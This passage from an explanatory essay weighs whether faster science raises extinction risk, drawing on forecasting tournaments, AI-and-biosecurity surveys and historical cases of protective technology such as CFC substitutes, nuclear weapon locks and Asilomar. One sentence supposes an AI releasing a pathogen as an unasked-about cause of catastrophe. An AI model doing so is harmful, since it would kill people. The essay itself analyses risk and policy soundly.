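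The calculation includes the rise in risk that forecasters expected but not the fall. In the model, the danger lasts until something unrelated to ordinary science, such as transformative AI, changes the world completely. This has a 2% chance each year, so the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average. Starting it a year early makes it about 2% longer, and science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to offset that. Clancy estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%.

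Clancy thinks it quite possible that ordinary science can also end the danger. If it can, faster science could reduce the total risk, as in the models of state risk.

### Whether to trust the superforecasters

The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 143, so whether faster science does more good than harm depends heavily on which group is right. Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right.

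He points out that the people who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among experts, the best fifth of predictors put total extinction risk by 2100 at 1.1%, and the worst fifth put it at 32%. The figures for superforecasters were 0.4% and 7%. He takes this as a sign that people who understood both sides' arguments were less worried. But people often assume that others think as they do, so somebody with an unusually high estimate would probably predict others' answers badly even if the estimate were correct.

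Clancy also suspects that some experts are generally pessimistic. The third of participants most worried about AI saw a 0.14% chance that a natural event such as an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Pessimists may be more likely to study catastrophes for a living, and excessive optimists should do badly in forecasting contests. But contests are less likely to expose excessive optimism about very rare events, because a forecaster who always predicts that nothing terrible will happen can be right for decades.

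His evidence on track records is thin. In a 2014 study, experts estimated the chance of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, but only one seems to have happened. If attacks are independent and the true average is 2.75, there would still be one or none about a quarter of the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published after Clancy wrote, provides better evidence. It covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Experts expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on climate technology. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, though superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance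 and experts 8.6%. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed only 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

The typical person in either group also failed to beat a formula that predicted no change. More importantly for Clancy's argument, people's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's view of extinction.

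The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. The median expert gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by 2050, but expected no biological attacks killing even 100,000 people by then. Accidental releases could explain part of the difference. Williams suggests that respondents may not have connected their answers, or may have been thinking of causes that the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

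The sample also included only 14 people who counted as experts on biological risk, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey that produced the 1% estimate for extinction. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. The forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argues that such a survey cannot show what biologists in general believe, and that a 2026 survey of experienced biosecurity experts is better evidence. Those experts were slightly more worried about natural pathogens than engineered ones, but only 13 people responded.

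Even someone who mostly trusts the superforecasters should use a higher estimate than theirs. Giving the experts a one in four chance of being right makes the average extinction risk about 0.006% a year, 36 times the superforecasters' figure. In Clancy's preferred model, this reduces the threshold from about 19,000 years of present welfare to about 480.

He sees two further reasons for optimism and gives each an even chance. The first is that the discoveries that make the danger possible have already been made, so slowing science would not delay it. The second is that faster science could end the danger. Taking both into account, he puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%. He accepts that even this small chance could be decisive if the future is valuable enough, but he is reluctant to rely on models this far from historical experience. He recommends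 speeding up science and paying separately to reduce its dangers.

### Newer forecasts and the effect of safeguards

Later surveys have asked about nearer dates and smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

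Later in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 other people, including virologists, about a similar kind of outbreak. AI had passed the test by then, but their median estimate was still 0.3%, so the risk has not necessarily risen fivefold. Either the earlier experts overestimated how much the test result would matter, or the new panel did not fully account for it.

The same panel also tried to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which AI failed to help novices complete the core tasks. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would succeed, but only 5% did. Superforecasters predicted 16%, which was closer than the virologists' 40%. This modestly supports Clancy's preference, although the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance. After learning the result, forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of outbreak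 risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, which may prove too low if forecasters are still underestimating AI progress.

The July 2025 study also asked how far safeguards could bring the risk back down. In one scenario, AI enables half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk rises from 0.3% to 1.25%. It then falls to 0.4% if two safeguards are in place:

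- AI companies keep their most capable models under their own control, instead of letting people download them, and stop users from getting round the models' safety rules.
- Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen both customers and orders.

The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine tenths of the added risk. If the yearly rates lasted for a century, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 72% without the safeguards and 33% with them, compared with 26% at the original rate. A simple model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives similar estimates. It puts the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI helps many more science graduates make such viruses and plan attacks.

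These figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Only about 3% of the experts invited to the July 2025 study completed it, perhaps because it took 5 to 15 hours. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also far from extinction, and the forecast applies only if governments and companies put the safeguards in place.

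## Attempts to develop defences ahead of dangers

Whether defence can outpace attack may depend partly on what people choose to develop first. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) argued that it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because some country or company would get round any ban. But people can affect how fast different technologies develop, and sometimes the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He repeated this principle, now usually called differential technology development, in *Superintelligence* (2014).

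If a weapon would otherwise arrive ten years before the defence against it, delaying the weapon by five years and bringing the defence forward by five closes the gap, even though people still invent both.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea for governments and research funders. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology:

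- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as a lock on a weapon does.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without modifying it, as respirators do.
- Substitutes provide similar benefits at less risk, as solar power does compared with coal.

The approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can help even after a harmful technology has spread widely.

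### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme in a 2023 essay and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). He wants faster development of technology that is more useful for building and protecting than for destroying, including defences against physical attacks, disease, hacking and misinformation.

Unlike Bostrom, Buterin also requires that protection not depend on giving more power to central authorities. He thinks those authorities are often a source of danger, and that when attack is easy, somebody can offer protection and then stay in power permanently. In the pandemic he imagines for 2042, buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers can detect the new virus a day after scientists sequence it. About 60% of people voluntarily wear masks when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, which is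 enough to end the outbreak within two months.

Buterin's 2023 essay said little about slowing dangerous technology. Critics replied that superintelligent AI might be only a few years away, too soon for most defences to be ready. He found this the most compelling objection. He now supports legal liability for harm from AI, perhaps including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week, and the bodies could approve only all the chips or none.

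This brings his programme closer to Bostrom's but conflicts with his distrust of central control. The all-or-nothing rule would stop the three bodies from favouring one company or country, but they could still switch off most of the world's AI.

### Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were introduced as a safer replacement for toxic ammonia in refrigerators. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned them from most spray cans by 1978, but CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning had no easy replacement. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use by 1998, and they later agreed to a complete ban. Production fell by more than 80% within a decade.

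Some accounts credit this success to substitutes that industry had already developed. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by comparing the number of patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes with the number that mentioned similar chemicals unrelated to ozone. Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before the 1987 agreement. The agreement raised the number of patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%, or by 135% and 180% using a more cautious method. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have patented them at once, but the number of patents rose gradually. Chemists had known about the molecules for decades, but still had to test their toxicity and adapt them to existing equipment.

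The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so companies expected the limits to last. Industry thought it could meet the first target, and the research that target prompted made stricter ones cheaper to meet. Rich countries have also paid more than $4 billion to help poorer ones comply.

The ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole over Antarctica was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, according to Wang's *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (2026), which reports on the World Meteorological Organization's annual bulletin. A single year is weak evidence of recovery, because the weather also affects the hole's size. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) warns that space debris and emissions from chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

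Hydrofluorocarbons, the substitutes that industry eventually adopted, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them too, which should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

In this case, the limit came before most of the protective research. That order was safe because ozone loss is gradual and the atmosphere can tolerate some violations, whereas a contagious pathogen would leave no time to find and stop them. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

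### Locks on nuclear weapons

In 1960, members of a US congressional committee visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in one case guarded by a single American soldier. An allied pilot might have been able to use a bomb without permission. Engineers at an American weapons laboratory had already designed a lock that required a code, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

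Nobody is known to have set off a nuclear weapon without authority, but it is unclear how often people would have tried without central control. Central control of Soviet weapons had a clearer benefit in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left thousands of warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Moscow still controlled the codes, so the new governments could not easily have used the warheads.

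Locks on nuclear weapons succeeded because they were cheap and governments wanted to control their own weapons. They also made rivals safer without weakening deterrence, so the United States had reason to tell the Soviet Union about the idea. Progress was slower where officers feared a lock might prevent retaliation. Until 1997, American submarine crews could physically launch their missiles without a code from outside. Locks cannot stop a leader from ordering an attack because of a false alarm.

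### The Asilomar rules on gene splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. One of them, Paul Berg, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments.

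About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those that seemed more dangerous, and to put off the most dangerous ones. For some experiments, researchers would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Nobody had such bacteria yet, and the microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his colleagues needed more than a year to produce a strain that met the requirements. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than feared. By 1982, patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

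No known epidemic has resulted from these experiments, but they may have been safe anyway. The better evidence is that scientists delayed a promising technology long enough to develop a safety technology, while losing few of its benefits. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes a theoretical case for a similar approach, in which regulators limit how widely people use a technology and adjust the limit as they learn. Delay also allows time to find protective measures, which may be harder to find once the technology is widely used.

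Rules on gene splicing were easier to enforce in 1975 because few laboratories could do it and many depended on the same public funders. The Asilomar meeting that year covered accidents but left out biological weapons.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union had helped negotiate it, but was secretly expanding its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

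In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the international ban on biological weapons took effect.

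The treaty had no inspectors, and much of the equipment for making biological weapons also has legitimate uses. A country that cheated might gain a military advantage over those that complied, and suspicion that others were cheating strengthened the incentive to cheat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991.

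The programme also took advantage of the eradication of smallpox. The Soviet Union had proposed the worldwide campaign against the disease and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Once smallpox was gone, countries stopped vaccinating, which left younger people without immunity and made the virus a more effective weapon.

### Conditions for success

| Measure | Benefit of refusing or cheating | Chance of detection |
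|---|---|---|
| CFC limits | Modest, and reduced by trade penalties | High, because scientists measure CFCs in the air |
| Nuclear locks | Little for governments, which want control of their weapons | Low for outsiders |
| Asilomar rules | A head start in research | Fairly high, because scientists publish their results |
| Ban on biological weapons | A possible military advantage | Low |

In all three successes, the outcome depended mostly on a small number of companies, governments or laboratories, and they could accept the measure without giving up much. Detecting cheating mattered less for nuclear locks because governments had their own reasons to install them. The ban on biological weapons failed where cheating was both attractive and easy to hide.

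Nielsen (2024) adds in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that markets provide safety well when customers can see the danger to themselves. After several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or shared by everyone. Buyers could see the benefit of a refrigerator that would not poison them, but had little reason to pay more for one that protected the ozone layer.

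Four famous cases cannot show how often such efforts succeed. The three successes also dealt mainly with pollution, accidents and unauthorised use. None had to stop a group determined to cause a catastrophe and able to do so alone.

### Technologies that serve both attack and defence

Von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful techniques from harmful ones, and Nielsen finds that well-informed people often disagree about which are which. A vaccine, for example, could help a country attack its enemies by releasing the disease and denying them the vaccine. Bostrom lists some forms of geoengineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the climate) among the technologies to avoid, while others see it as protection against global warming. In 2002, Bostrom also recommended developing surveillance as quickly as possible, but Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

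Nielsen still considers some technologies clearly defensive, such as fire-resistant building materials. He recommends that independent people regularly reassess less certain cases. Asking who will have access also helps. The open-source vaccines Buterin supports would partly address the worry about vaccines as weapons, because a country cannot easily deny its enemies a vaccine they know how to make.

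People who accept the principle can still draw opposite conclusions from it. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligent AI early because it could help reduce other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by one percentage point. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it added less than one percentage point of risk from other causes. Ord's estimates imply that those causes add about 0.1% a year, which favours delay by a wide margin. But if a year of research removed only 0.05 percentage points, the same reasoning would favour speed.

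### Whether defences can cover every danger

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher doubt that defensive acceleration can succeed on its own. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they argue that if powerful AI becomes widely available, defences will have to work against every weapon of mass destruction it helps people build. They expect some, such as biological weapons, to be much easier to make than to stop. Deterrence would not stop suicidal terrorists either.

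A society has to be ready for every weapon it might face. If it has a 95% chance of being ready for each of ten weapons, and those chances are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of being ready for all ten.

Barnett and Scher accept that defensive technology could avoid some of the risks, and that controls on the supply of dangerous materials and equipment would make the approach more realistic. Their objection is therefore strongest against relying on defence alone, which Bostrom does not recommend and Buterin has not recommended since 2025. Buterin replies that proposals to slow technology also have a weakness, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He thinks limits can work for a while, as they have against the spread of nuclear weapons, but not for ever. A halt has to hold in every country capable of breaking it, just as defences have to hold against every weapon. If both were used,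 the failure of one would at least not be immediately fatal.

### Many balances instead of one

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay from The Course Correct, objects that a defence can make one conflict less likely and another more likely. It measures the offence-defence balance of each conflict as the attacker's cost compared with the defender's. In its example, Countryland is exposed to invasion and Nationplace is mountainous. To seize half of Nationplace, Countryland must spend $3 for every $1 that Nationplace spends on defence, so the balance is 3:1. The balance for seizing all of it is only 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to defend everywhere. Slightly better defences might therefore lead Countryland to try for the whole country instead of half.

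Nationplace has built its forces for attack, and needs to spend only $1 for every $6 that Countryland spends on defence, a balance of 1:6. The essay multiplies the two to get a compound balance:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A result below 1 favours attack. Suppose Nationplace would spend $1 billion on either attack or defence, while Countryland would need $3 billion to attack but $6 billion to defend itself. Attacking then costs Countryland half as much as defending. For each dollar Nationplace spends, Countryland must spend $6 if Nationplace is attacking, but only $3 if it is defending. Both countries therefore gain more relative to their rival by attacking, even though Nationplace is also good at defence.

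They might choose differently if they cared only about their own costs. If Nationplace's defence cost $4 billion and its attack $1 billion, Countryland would need $12 billion to attack and $6 billion to defend. The compound balance would still be 1:2, but defence would be cheaper than attack for Countryland. A compound balance below 1 guarantees only that attack is cheaper than defence for at least one of the two.

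Countryland then builds a wall that improves its balance as defender from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance becomes 3:1, so both countries now prefer defence. But a wall like this can make a biological attack more attractive, as described earlier, and a third country, Stateground, has contagious weapons. If the compound balance with Stateground is 1:50, the geometric mean of the two compound balances is √(3 × 1/50), or about 1:4, which favours attack overall.

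The essay leaves open how best to combine balances. An average would be a poor guide to existential risk, because risks add up and a strong defence in one conflict cannot offset a weakness in another. For example, raising the first balance from 3:1 to 50:1 would bring the average to 1:1 without making Stateground's attack any harder.

The essay still supports careful work on defences, but argues that people concerned about catastrophic risk put too much effort into them and too little into alliances and political institutions. In the example, an alliance with Stateground might prevent the attack more cheaply than any technology. This advice is most useful against rival states and much less useful against a lone terrorist, who is always the attacker and has no interest in an alliance.

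### Current spending on defences

Nobody publishes a total for spending on protective technology, and one would be hard to calculate because people disagree about what counts as protective. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, private interest has grown since Buterin's first essay, which inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for defensive technology companies.

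Governments spend far more, though not necessarily on the defences most relevant to existential risk. In 2025, the US Congress provided about $24 billion for missile defence, to be spent over several years. That is about twelve times what the US infectious disease institute spent that year on outside research into biodefence and emerging diseases. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, and around 2020 its United Nations support office had a budget of about $1.4 million a year.
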